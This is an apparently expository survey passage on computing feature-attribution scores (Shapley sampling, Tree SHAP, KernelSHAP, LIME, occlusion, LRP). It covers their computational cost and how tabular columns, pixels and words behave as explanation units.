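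The method was far slower on the heart-rhythm table, taking more than an hour to explain one prediction of boosted naive Bayes. At the worst-case figure of 65,000 draws, 279 features require 36 million model runs. Because of this result, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had reservations about using the method with several hundred features. They also considered whether anyone could understand such a long explanation, and noted that even models designed to be transparent become harder to follow at that size. They defended the method by pointing out that analysts often discard irrelevant columns before training, and that columns the final model does not use need no score.

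Štrumbelj and Kononenko's examples from smaller tables are easy to read. A decision tree classified an animal as a bird because it had feathers. A random forest gave the same answer, but its scores were spread over two legs, feathers, no teeth and no hair. For one patient in the oncology table, another random forest predicted that the cancer would not return, mainly because few lymph nodes contained cancer cells. The only substantial score against this prediction was for the high proportion of removed nodes that contained cancer. They write that oncologists found such explanations very useful, but they do not report a formal test with oncologists.

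### The 2014 version

*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, online 2013, print 2014) extended the 2010 method from classifiers to models that predict numerical values, and changed how it draws random cases. The 2010 version treats all values of a feature as equally likely, whereas the revised version draws each value as often as it occurs in the data. Both versions draw each feature's value independently of the others.

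This can change the scores considerably. In the earlier tumour grade example, weighting the grades by frequency gave a score of 42 points. Weighting them equally would raise the average prediction without the grade from 38% to 47% and reduce the score to 33 points.

The revised algorithm also distributes its draws more efficiently. It starts with a minimum number for each feature, estimates the variances, and then gives each further draw to the feature where it will reduce the expected error most. If one feature has a variance of 0.16 and another 0.01, the first gets about four times as many draws when the aim is to minimise the squared error. Replacing ordinary random numbers with a sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly helped too, but less. On test tables with up to 50 features, the method could explain predictions for a few dozen features within seconds, whatever the type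 of model.

Another addition was a plot of how each value of a feature affects predictions on average. The plot doesn't require going through subsets of features. When the features are independent, a value's average score is the model's average prediction after every case is given that value, minus the average of the original predictions.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko also tested whether the scores help people predict a model's output. They gave 122 computer science students seven cases with the model's predictions and asked them to predict its output for four more, using pencil and paper. In one task, the model predicted how often crickets chirp. Its features were temperature, humidity and the cricket's length, but its output depended only on temperature. In the other, it predicted how many insects an insecticide kills. Each student worked first without the scores and then with them. In one variant,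 56 students did the same task twice, so they could be expected to improve somewhat with practice. In the other, 66 students had a different task the second time, and their errors were still significantly lower with the scores. Practice could have contributed there too, though Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought this unlikely with such short tasks. Both tasks had only three features, so the result is little evidence of whether explanations with hundreds would help.

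### Exact scores for decision trees

Later researchers made the sampling more efficient. Lundberg and Lee (2016) were the first, estimating the scores by weighted regression in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. Their work led to the methods now known as SHAP, including the estimator KernelSHAP. For models built from decision trees, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) showed how to compute the scores exactly without going through the subsets one by one.

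A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains a number. To simulate a missing feature, the Tree SHAP algorithm follows both branches at every test of that feature and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect that leaf's part in the average. With 100 features and a tree of depth 10, a path tests at most 10 of them, so at least 90 can be present or absent without making a difference.

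The Shapley weight depends only on the size of a subset, so the algorithm can avoid listing even the subsets of those 10 features. It moves down the tree once, tracking what proportion of the subsets of each size reaches each branch. This reduces the computing time for T trees with L leaves and depth D from the order of T × L × 2ᴰ to T × L × D². Many common tree models add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees, and the scores add up in the same way. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain, whereas sampling with 65,000 draws per feature would have needed 13 million model runs.

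Lundberg, Erion and Lee also compared the scores with an older shortcut for trees, named after its inventor, Saabas. It follows the case down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its question. They used two small models of disease risk. Model A outputs 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 points whenever the patient has a cough. If all four combinations are equally common, a patient with both symptoms gets these scores:

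| Method | Fever, model A | Cough, model A | Fever, model B | Cough, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in model B than in model A, but its Saabas score falls from 40 to 25 because model B splits on cough first. Cough's Shapley value, which averages over both orders, rises from 30 to 35. The researchers showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split.

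The algorithm soon became part of XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used libraries for tree models. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) applied it to medical tables with 79, 333 and 2,185 features. For the table with 333 features, on kidney disease, they estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time, and more than three years for the interactions between pairs of features. On all three tables, boosted trees also predicted better than neural networks and linear models, so choosing a model with fast exact explanations did not reduce accuracy.

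*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses another formula for the Shapley value. It includes each of the other features independently with probability p, takes the average effect of adding feature i, and averages that over all p from 0 to 1. In 1 OR 1, the first input adds 1/4 only if the second is absent, which has probability 1 − p, so its average effect is (1 − p)/4. Averaging this over all p again gives 1/8. For trees, the average effect is a polynomial in p, and evaluating it at eight values of p was enough to reach the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

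Their program took 5.6 seconds on an ordinary processor to explain 1,000 predictions of a model with 784 features and 10,000 trees. A model of house prices with only eight features took 7.7 seconds, because its trees had more leaves in total. The number of features was no longer the main influence on running time. XGBoost's release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*, list the algorithm as the library's new method for these scores, which users can obtain with a single command.

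Tree SHAP's scores are "exact" only in their arithmetic. One version uses the training counts stored in the tree, and the other uses marginal replacement with a reference dataset. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give different scores whenever features are correlated. The version with stored counts is faster and more common, but Wettenstein and colleagues point out that it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions.

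### Models without a shortcut

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states that exact calculation is generally feasible only if the algorithm can exploit the model's structure, as it can with trees, linear models, Gaussian processes and certain graph neural networks. Marzouk and Bassan (2025) show in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that the difficulty also depends on the version of the score and how the data are distributed.

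General neural networks have no such shortcut. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard program that goes through all the subsets. Using a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, the program ran out of memory on tables with more than 20 features. The paper's own algorithm divides the subsets into groups and calculates upper and lower limits for the network's output within each group. If the two limits are equal, the group needs no more work. Otherwise the algorithm splits the group according to whether one more feature is present. It continues until the upper and lower limits on the scores are equal or close enough.

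This produced exact scores for tables with up to 25 features, in about five minutes for the largest. For a table with 60 features, it narrowed each score to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but could not find the exact scores in the ten minutes allowed. It did not reach even that 10% precision on three other tables with fewer than 60 features. Boetius and colleagues also explained a network that recognises handwritten digits, after grouping the pixels into an 8 × 8 grid. The grid's 64 squares have more than 10¹⁹ subsets, but computing the exact scores took only 34 seconds because the network's output was the same for many subsets.

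## What engineered features supply, and what pixels and words lack

People choose a table's columns for their meaning before anyone trains a model, so explanations of tables can use the columns as they are. Explanations of images nearly always group the pixels, as Boetius and colleagues did with their 8 × 8 grid.

### What a good column provides

A column's name lets a reader judge whether its score makes sense. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions a case in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome. The correlation held in both the training and validation data, so the model's accuracy did not reveal the problem. An explanation that lists "patient ID" among the reasons for a diagnosis would reveal it, because an ID number has nothing to do with illness.

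A column also means the same thing in every row, such as the number of affected lymph nodes for each patient, so an analyst can compare the column's importance scores between patients or add them up over a dataset.

Absence is also easy to interpret. Not knowing a tumour's grade means averaging the prediction over the three grades. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache are evidence for flu, and "no fatigue" is evidence against it. "No fatigue" is an ordinary entry in a patient's record that a doctor knows how to interpret.

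Finally, changing one good column can be enough to change the prediction, because people have condensed the relevant information into a single number. The heart-rhythm table has one entry for QRS duration. In a raw electrocardiogram with 500 readings a second, a QRS signal of 0.1 seconds covers 50 readings, and removing one of them would hardly affect the prediction. Some tables lack this advantage, such as those that list the same length in both centimetres and inches.

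### Pixels repeat their neighbours

A pixel position, such as row 112 and column 80, has no fixed meaning across photographs. It may show a dog's ear in one and the sky in the next, so adding up its scores over many photographs would be pointless. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) point out in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* that a person viewing a single pixel alone can't tell where it belongs in the image or what it means. A pixel also has no natural value for "absent", since black and grey are colours that a real pixel can have.

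A pixel also has little influence on its own, because its neighbours contain almost the same information. Suppose a network recognises an eye when at least 60 of the 100 pixels in a small square are dark. If all 100 are dark, removing one leaves 99 and the output stays the same, so one-at-a-time removal gives every pixel a score of zero. The output changes only once 41 pixels are removed. This is the "1 OR 1" problem on a larger scale. The Shapley value would give each pixel 1% of the total effect, which is a fair division, but the reader could not learn from any single score that the network had found an eye.

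*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) applied the 2008 method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko to photographs. The researchers expected that removing one pixel would have no effect, but it measurably changed the output of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Redundancy among pixels therefore does not always reduce a single pixel's influence to zero. However, the signs of the scores were hard to interpret, so the map did not clearly show which parts of the image counted for the predicted class and which counted against it.

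Conditional replacement increases the effect of redundancy. Zintgraf and colleagues drew replacement values that fitted the surrounding pixels, so a pixel could get a high score only if it mattered to the network and was hard to predict from its surroundings. They then removed square patches instead of single pixels, and gave each pixel the average score of the patches that contained it.

### Words are closer to columns

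Words share more of the advantages of table columns than pixels do. Martens and Provost note that people can understand many words without any context, and that removing a word from a document always sets its count to zero. Zero is an ordinary value for a word count, since most documents lack most of the vocabulary.

Words can therefore reveal errors, much as "patient ID" does. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It classified 94% of new messages correctly, but the explanation attributed one prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A reader can see that this word is a bad reason for the prediction, but would have to investigate further to judge a high score for one pixel.

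But words are less reliable than columns because their meaning depends on their neighbours, as "interesting" does after "not", and because they can be redundant. In one of Martens and Provost's examples, the classifier stopped labelling a web page as adult content only when six words, including "welcome", "enter" and "adult", had all been removed.

### Too many scores to read

Martens and Provost object to scoring every word because they doubt that anyone could understand a list of thousands of scores. Even a reader who looks only at the highest scores cannot tell which word or combination of words determined the class. If the top ten words have scores between 3 and 5, for example, the decision might depend on the first two together or on all ten. Martens and Provost therefore search for a small set of words whose removal changes the class.

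This objection applies less to images, because a heat map can display 50,176 scores at once, with high scores shown brighter. Viewers who see a bright area over a dog's face can call it "the face", although the individual pixels have no names. The map still doesn't show whether the prediction required the whole face or whether either eye would have been enough.

### The sliding grey square

The simplest way to handle redundancy between pixels is to remove many neighbouring pixels together. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network and recorded the probability of the correct class. They repeated this with the square in different positions to build a map of the probabilities. Low values on the map mark the places where covering the image lowers the probability most.

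One photograph shows a Pomeranian, a small dog, with a ball. When a square covered the dog's face but left the ball visible, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's most likely answer was "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the network was most sensitive to the wheel. A reader can understand these results because each square covers something recognisable.

The analyst has to choose the size of the square and the stride, which is how far it moves each time. For an image with sides of n pixels, a square with sides of p pixels and a stride of s, the number of positions is

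((n − p) / s + 1)²

if the steps fit exactly. A square of 32 × 32 pixels on an image of 224 × 224 has 37,249 positions at a stride of 1, 625 at a stride of 8 and 49 at a stride of 32. With the largest of these strides the squares don't overlap, so an eye on the border between two squares is never fully covered. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, left both choices to the user of their software.

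The size of the square affects the map even at a stride of 1. If the prediction depends on one small spot, it falls whenever the square covers that spot, so the map shows a block about as large as the square. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found that the area that seemed to support the prediction for a photograph of a burning match grew with the square. The size of a highlighted area may therefore depend more on the square than on the object.

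There is no agreed size. Zintgraf and colleagues compared several and chose 10 × 10 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) compared sizes from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 and also chose by how the maps looked. It chose 35 × 35, which has twelve times the area, though the networks and replacement values also differed.

### LIME: switching units on and off

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes many units at once in random combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues separate the features that the model uses from the units that the reader sees. A text model may turn each word into a long list of numbers, but the explanation only refers to whether the word is present. The procedure for one prediction is:

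1. Divide the input into units. For text, these are the different words. For an image, they are superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels.
2. Choose at random how many units to keep, and then which ones. Delete the other words or paint the other superpixels grey.
3. Record the choice as a list z, with 1 for each unit that stays and 0 for each that goes, and run the model on the altered input.
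4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N altered inputs.
5. Give each altered input the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls.
6. Fit a linear model g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, choosing the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of the squared differences between g(z) and the model's output.

The coefficients w₁, w₂, … are the attribution scores. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues score at most K units, with K set to 10 for photographs. They select these units with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then refit the linear model using only those units.

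LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered inputs. It took about ten minutes to explain one from Google's Inception image network.

The units limit what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The colour is spread over the whole image, so no set of superpixels can explain the label. A linear model also cannot represent interactions between units, even when the units are well chosen.

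### "Not interesting"

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with the phrase "not interesting". A model that rates the sentiment of reviews scores the phrase as negative. Removing "interesting" makes the text less negative, so removing one word at a time gives "interesting" a negative score, as if it were a criticism.

Some invented numbers show how other methods treat the phrase. Suppose the model's output is 0 with neither word, −0.3 with "not" alone, +0.8 with "interesting" alone and −0.6 with both. If LIME uses these four versions equally often, its scores depend on the weights:

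| Method | Score of "not" | Score of "interesting" |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time removal | −1.40 | −0.30 |
| Shapley value | −0.85 | +0.25 |
| LIME, equal weights | −0.85 | +0.25 |
| LIME, weight halved for each missing word | −1.03 | +0.07 |
| LIME, weight divided by five for each missing word | −1.22 | −0.12 |

LIME with equal weights matches the Shapley value here because there are only two words. As more of the weight goes to versions close to the original, LIME's scores approach those of one-at-a-time removal, and the score of "interesting" changes from positive to negative, even though the model is the same in every row. No row shows that "not" reverses the meaning of "interesting", because a single score per word can't represent how one word affects another.

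### How the segmentation changes the result

For images, LIME's result also depends on the algorithm that forms the superpixels. Schallner and colleagues tested this on a network that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells. They marked the relevant area by hand and compared it with LIME's most important superpixel in 85 images that the network had correctly classified as infected. The average overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.52 with Quickshift, LIME's default algorithm, and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed, which produces small, even regions. Adjusting Quickshift's settings raised its overlap to 0.89.

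Schallner and colleagues tuned the algorithms to match the marked areas, so the results show that the segmentation matters but don't show which explanation is most faithful to the network. A network may rely on something other than the parasite, in which case a faithful explanation would overlap little with the marked areas.

Superpixels fit scanned documents particularly badly because they follow colour and position instead of lines and blocks of text. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used several kinds of units to explain a network's classifications of invoices, budgets and forms. They measured how well repeated LIME runs agreed on the ranking of the units, and how well LIME's linear model fitted the network's outputs. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

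| Units | Agreement between runs | Fit of the linear model (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Boxes around pieces of text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results to units that match the structure of the page. However, the plain grid, which ignores the text, gave the most stable rankings, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the rankings much less stable. The number of units therefore seems to affect stability at least as much as their meaning does.

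Using meaningful units mattered more for finding a flaw in the network. Many documents in this collection carry class-specific ID codes, and earlier studies had shown that networks use them as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents. With text boxes as the units, LIME ranked the code first in 15 documents. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five units in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39, because the superpixels had merged the small code with the background around it. Selecting the 15 documents by the text-box result favours the text boxes, but the shortcut is real, since obscuring the codes makes such networks less accurate.

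The units can matter more than the formula that turns model outputs into scores. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and formula on three image networks. They rated each combination by covering the image in order of the scores and tracking how the prediction changed. With thousands of random samples per image, four formulas, including LIME's and SHAP's, all had average ratings between 24% and 26%. Segmentation made a significant difference, as did blending the scores of neighbouring units to give each pixel its own value. With only 50 samples, the formula mattered too, with LIME's rated at 6.8% and averaging the outputs rated at 16%.

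### Coarse, fine or nested units

Removing or perturbing inputs in large groups requires fewer model runs and gives a shorter explanation, but it hides detail. *Feature Ablation* in Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, treats every number in the input as a separate feature by default. This suits a table, but a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Users can supply a mask that groups the numbers, but every number in a group then gets the same score, whether or not it affected the prediction.

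Small units preserve detail but require more model runs. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) examined RISE, a method that covers random cells of a grid. Grids with fewer than 6 cells per side gave accurate but coarse maps, while those with more than 12 gave noisy maps unless the analyst ran the model over 10,000 times. Small cells are also less likely to cover a whole object at once, so redundancy becomes a problem again.

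Any grouping also involves a human choice, because even when an algorithm draws the boundaries, someone chose the algorithm and its settings. Automatic superpixels can combine different objects, so *LIMEcraft* (2021) makes this choice explicit by letting users select regions by hand. An expert can then test a specific suspicion, but may leave out a region that nobody suspected.

Nested units postpone the choice by starting with large regions and dividing them only where necessary. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build a tree of regions from the bottom up. Their algorithm starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges two adjacent regions, preferring pairs with similar colours, a small area and a short boundary, until the whole image is one region. The explanation then works down the tree. If the image divides into regions A and B, the score of A is

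½ × [f(A and B) − f(B)] + ½ × [f(A) − f(neither)]

where f is the network's output when only the named regions are visible. This is A's Shapley value when there are just two features. When the algorithm later divides A, it keeps B whole, either fully visible or fully covered. These scores are called Owen values, and they avoid most of the subsets that Shapley values for single pixels would need.

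Dividing every region would still take on the order of 4ᵈ model runs for a tree with d levels. A 224 × 224 pixel image needs at least 16 levels to reach single pixels, which would take about four billion runs. The algorithm therefore divides the highest-scoring region next and stops after a fixed number of runs. If the parts of a region have strong but opposite effects, their total can be near zero, and the algorithm may leave the region undivided.

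Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with other methods on seven image tasks, and it generally did better, even with only 100 model runs. Twenty people also ranked four kinds of maps by helpfulness. They put ShapBPT first in 51% of cases, LIME in 10% and a version that divides the image into rectangles in 6%. This ranking is weak evidence of faithfulness, because people may prefer maps that follow the outlines of objects even when the network used something else. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) also uses nested regions, for example dividing a photograph into a car and its background, then dividing each further, down to pixels.

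*Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (Yoshikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2024) estimates scores for large and small units together, such as sentences and their words. The method requires each large unit's score to equal the sum of its parts' scores, so model runs at one level also improve the estimates at the other. In a test with sets of photographs, some of which contained a cat, it located the cat about as well with 50 runs on superpixels as LIME did with 150.

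Jin and colleagues reject this requirement because they want the explanation to show interactions. They score each word and phrase separately, averaging over different surrounding words that a language model suggests. In the invented example, "not" scores −0.3 and "interesting" scores +0.8, which add up to +0.5, but the phrase scores −0.6, so the interaction is −1.1. For this phrase, no set of scores can both add up from words to phrases and show what each word contributes without the other.

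## How many model runs a reliable score needs

Larger units require fewer model runs because the input divides into fewer of them. With n units, removing each one alone takes n runs, plus one for the original input. Removing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 runs, and removing every possible combination takes 2ⁿ.

| Input | Units (n) | Each one alone | Every pair | Every subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small table | 20 | 20 | 190 | about 1 million |
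| Heart-rhythm record | 279 | 279 | 38,781 | about 10⁸⁴ |
| Pixels of a 224 × 224 image | 50,176 | 50,176 | about 1.26 billion | about 10¹⁵¹⁰⁴ |

At a millisecond per run, the single removals for the image would take 50 seconds and the pairs about two weeks. Running the model on every subset is impossible even for tiny images. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) estimates that exact Shapley values for a 10 × 10 pixel image would take tens of trillions of years, even at a nanosecond per run.

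### Why an error of 0.01 stops being useful

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method needs the same number of draws per feature regardless of how many features there are, but only if the tolerated error stays the same. Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is at most 1 for a probability. If all n features have positive scores, the average score is therefore at most 1/n.

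For 20 features, the average score is at most 0.05, so an error of 0.01 is tolerable. For the 50,176 pixels, the average is at most 0.00002, and an error of 0.01 is about 500 times as large. At most 100 pixels can score 0.01 or higher, so scoring every pixel zero would be within 0.01 of the correct score for nearly all of them but would explain nothing about the prediction.

The tolerated error therefore has to shrink as n grows. Štrumbelj and Kononenko did not calculate what this does to the number of runs, but their formula and measurements are enough for a rough estimate. Let the error be e = r/n, so that it is always the same fraction r of the largest possible average score. An error of 0.01 with 20 features corresponds to r = 0.2. One feature needs m = Z²σ²/e² draws, with Z = 2.576 for 99% confidence. For all n features together, with σ² standing for the average variance of a single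 draw, this gives

total draws = n × Z²σ² / e² = Z² × (n·σ²) × n² / r²

The 2010 paper gives the highest value of n·σ² for each of its 23 datasets. These values range from 0.14 to 1.62, and only four are above 1. They don't rise with the number of features. The heart-rhythm table has many features, but its value is only 0.28. This is probably because replacing a random case's values one by one with those of the explained case changes the output by at most 1 in total, and that change is divided among the features.

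Each draw takes two model runs. With n·σ² = 1 and r = 0.2, the total is 2 × 6.64 × n² / 0.04, or about 332n² runs:

| Units (n) | Largest possible average score | Tolerated error (0.2/n) | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 133,000 |
| 279 | 0.0036 | 0.0007 | 26 million |
| 50,176 | 0.00002 | 0.000004 | 835 billion |

At a millisecond per run, the image would take 26 years. With the error kept at 0.01, the same formula would give 133,000 runs for all three inputs, but for the image that is little more than one draw per pixel.

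The estimate assumes that n·σ² also stays near 1 for image networks, although the measurements come from tables with at most 279 features. That assumption fails for a model that computes the parity of all its features, because changing any one feature flips the output, so n·σ² grows in proportion to n. The estimate also assumes that the scores are positive (large positive and negative scores could cancel out), that the sampling errors follow a normal distribution, and that the analyst knows the variances in advance and can distribute the draws accordingly. Finally, it assumes that every score matters. If the analyst only wants to find five features that account for most of the prediction, an error of 0.01 is good enough for any n.

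A similar requirement applies when Shapley values measure how much each dataset contributes to a trained model. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, an estimate's relative error approaches zero as the number of contributors, I, grows if its absolute error shrinks faster than log(I)/I.

### Passing the output backwards

Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, objected that methods like that of Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid a network's internal calculations only by sampling from an exponentially large set of possible inputs. For networks with large inputs, this makes the explanation depend on the sample. The error of an average depends on the variance and the number of draws, so the size of the set is not a problem in itself. But the objection applies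 to images, where the error must be so small that few analysts could run the model enough times.

Their alternative, contribution propagation, runs the network once on the unaltered input and then divides the output among the nodes, starting from the end:

1. The last step is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. The contribution of each feature is its weight multiplied by its value.
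2. Every node in the layer below receives a share of the contribution of each node that it feeds into.
3. The second step repeats, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

In symbols, the contribution of node i is

C(i) = Σⱼ C(i | j) × C(j)

where the sum covers the nodes j that use i as an input, and C(i | j) is the share of j's contribution that goes to i. The shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each node j.

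A node divides its contribution among its inputs according to what it computes. Landecker and colleagues studied networks that alternate between two types of node. One type outputs the largest of its inputs, so the largest input gets the whole contribution, and tied inputs share it equally. The other type compares its inputs with a stored pattern, and inputs closer to the pattern get larger shares.

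The method was applied to a network that distinguished photographs of chairs from photographs of dalmatians with 94% accuracy. For 5 of 60 test images, the prediction was correct but seemed to depend more on the background than on the object. This was judged by eye, but an accuracy figure would not reveal this kind of flaw.

Contribution propagation can give very different scores from removal. If a node outputs the larger of its two inputs, 1 and 0.9, propagation gives all the credit to the first, although removing it would only lower the output to 0.9.

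Gradients are another way to score every pixel with a single backward pass. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated an image network near a given image I₀ by a linear function:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S(I) is the network's score for one class, and w is the gradient of S at I₀, with one entry for each colour value of each pixel. A pixel's score is the largest absolute value among its three colour entries. The pixels with the highest scores are those that need to change least to affect S(I) most.

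A gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Landecker and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂, whose weights are w = (2, 2):

| Input | Output | Gradient | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | 6 − 2 = 4 | (2, 2) | (6, −2) |
| (−1, 3) | −2 + 6 = 4 | (2, 2) | (−2, 6) |

The positive output comes from the first feature in one case and from the second in the other, but the gradient is the same in both. Removing each feature by setting it to zero would give exactly the contributions in the last column. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) mentions another weakness, that gradients often vanish when the prediction is close to its maximum. Integrated gradients, a later method, partly solves this by adding up the gradients along a path from a replacement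 image to the original.

### How well a backward pass matches removal

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced in 2015, also divides the output backwards through the network and keeps the total the same at every layer. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues tested whether LRP can replace one-at-a-time removal in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained the language model BERT to classify the sentiment of texts from the SST dataset and longer ones from IMDB. They removed each token (a word or part of a word) in turn by hiding it from the model, and compared the resulting scores with those of several backward methods.

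The average correlation between AttnLRP, a version of LRP designed for transformers, and one-at-a-time removal was only 0.22 on SST and 0.25 on IMDB. An older version, CP-LRP, reached 0.52 and 0.26. The correlation for integrated gradients was close to zero on both.

One reason for the mismatch is that LRP's result can depend on the order of the network's calculations. Take the function x₁x₂x₃ with the inputs 2, 3 and 4, whose output is 24. AttnLRP divides the contribution of a product equally between its two factors:

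| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, network computes (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP, network computes x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| One-at-a-time removal, either network | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Shapley value, either network | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When removed inputs are replaced with zero, both removal methods give the three inputs equal scores, because removing any one of them makes the output zero. You et al. tested two small networks that recognised handwritten digits. The networks computed the same function in a different order, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

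The other reason they identify is the softmax, which turns a transformer's raw attention values into weights that add up to 1. AttnLRP approximates this step with a linear function, while CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and skips it. On SST, skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers.

LRP's scores may still be useful despite these low correlations, because one-at-a-time removal itself misses redundant words, and longer texts contain more of them. When the researchers removed words in the order of their scores, both versions of LRP distinguished important from unimportant words better than one-at-a-time removal did. However, LRP's scores are a poor estimate of what removing each word would do.

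### Using each run for every score

KernelSHAP, the estimator that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work, keeps the removal but uses each model run to estimate all n scores at once. It works as follows:

1. Choose m random subsets of features to keep.
2. For each subset S, replace the other features and run the model to get the output v(S).
3. Find the scores whose sum over the features in S comes closest to v(S) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the output with every feature replaced. The scores of all n features have to add up to the output for the full input minus v(∅).

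"Closest" means the smallest weighted sum of squared differences, as in LIME, but with a specific weight for a subset of s features:

w(s) = 1 / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights, using every subset gives exactly the Shapley values. In 1 OR 1, for example, knowing either input raises the probability by 1/4, and so does knowing both. The regression would like to give each input a score of 1/4, but the two scores have to add up to 1/4, so each gets 1/8.

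An accurate estimate can still take thousands of runs per input, which *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) calls impractical for models that process images and text together.

KernelSHAP draws subsets with probabilities proportional to their weights, so it favours very small and very large ones. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) instead sample by leverage score, which measures how much a single data point, here a subset, can influence a regression. They proved that a subset of s out of n features has a leverage score of 1/C(n, s), so their method draws every subset size with equal probability. With 20 features, KernelSHAP keeps either one feature or all but one in 30% of its draws, while their algorithm, Leverage SHAP, does so in 11%.

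They also proved that a number of runs on the order of n log n is enough to bring the regression's error close to the minimum. The error of the scores themselves has another factor:

squared error of the scores ≤ ε × γ × (sum of the squared scores)

Here ε shrinks as the number of runs grows, and γ measures how badly a sum of separate scores fits the model's outputs. If the features contribute separately, γ is zero. In the experiments, a larger γ made all the regression methods less accurate.

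A larger input can increase γ. Suppose a prediction is spread over ten times as many features, each with about a tenth of the score, and the regression fits the outputs as badly as before. γ then grows about tenfold, and keeping the same relative error takes about a hundred times as many runs, the same n² growth as in the earlier estimate. KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP therefore avoid this growth only if interactions are weak.

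Musco and Witter tested the algorithms on eight tables, using tree models because Tree SHAP can compute their exact scores. On the hardest table, with ten model runs per feature, the average squared error relative to the squared scores was 11.8% for basic KernelSHAP, 2.3% for the optimised version in the SHAP software library and 1.4% for Leverage SHAP. Much of the improvement came from pairing each subset with its complement, which cut Leverage SHAP's error to about a quarter or less.

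Ten runs per feature takes little compute for a table, but an image with 50,176 pixels needs about half a million runs. Solving the regression also takes time proportional to m × n², where m is the number of runs and n is the number of features. For this image, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ operations.

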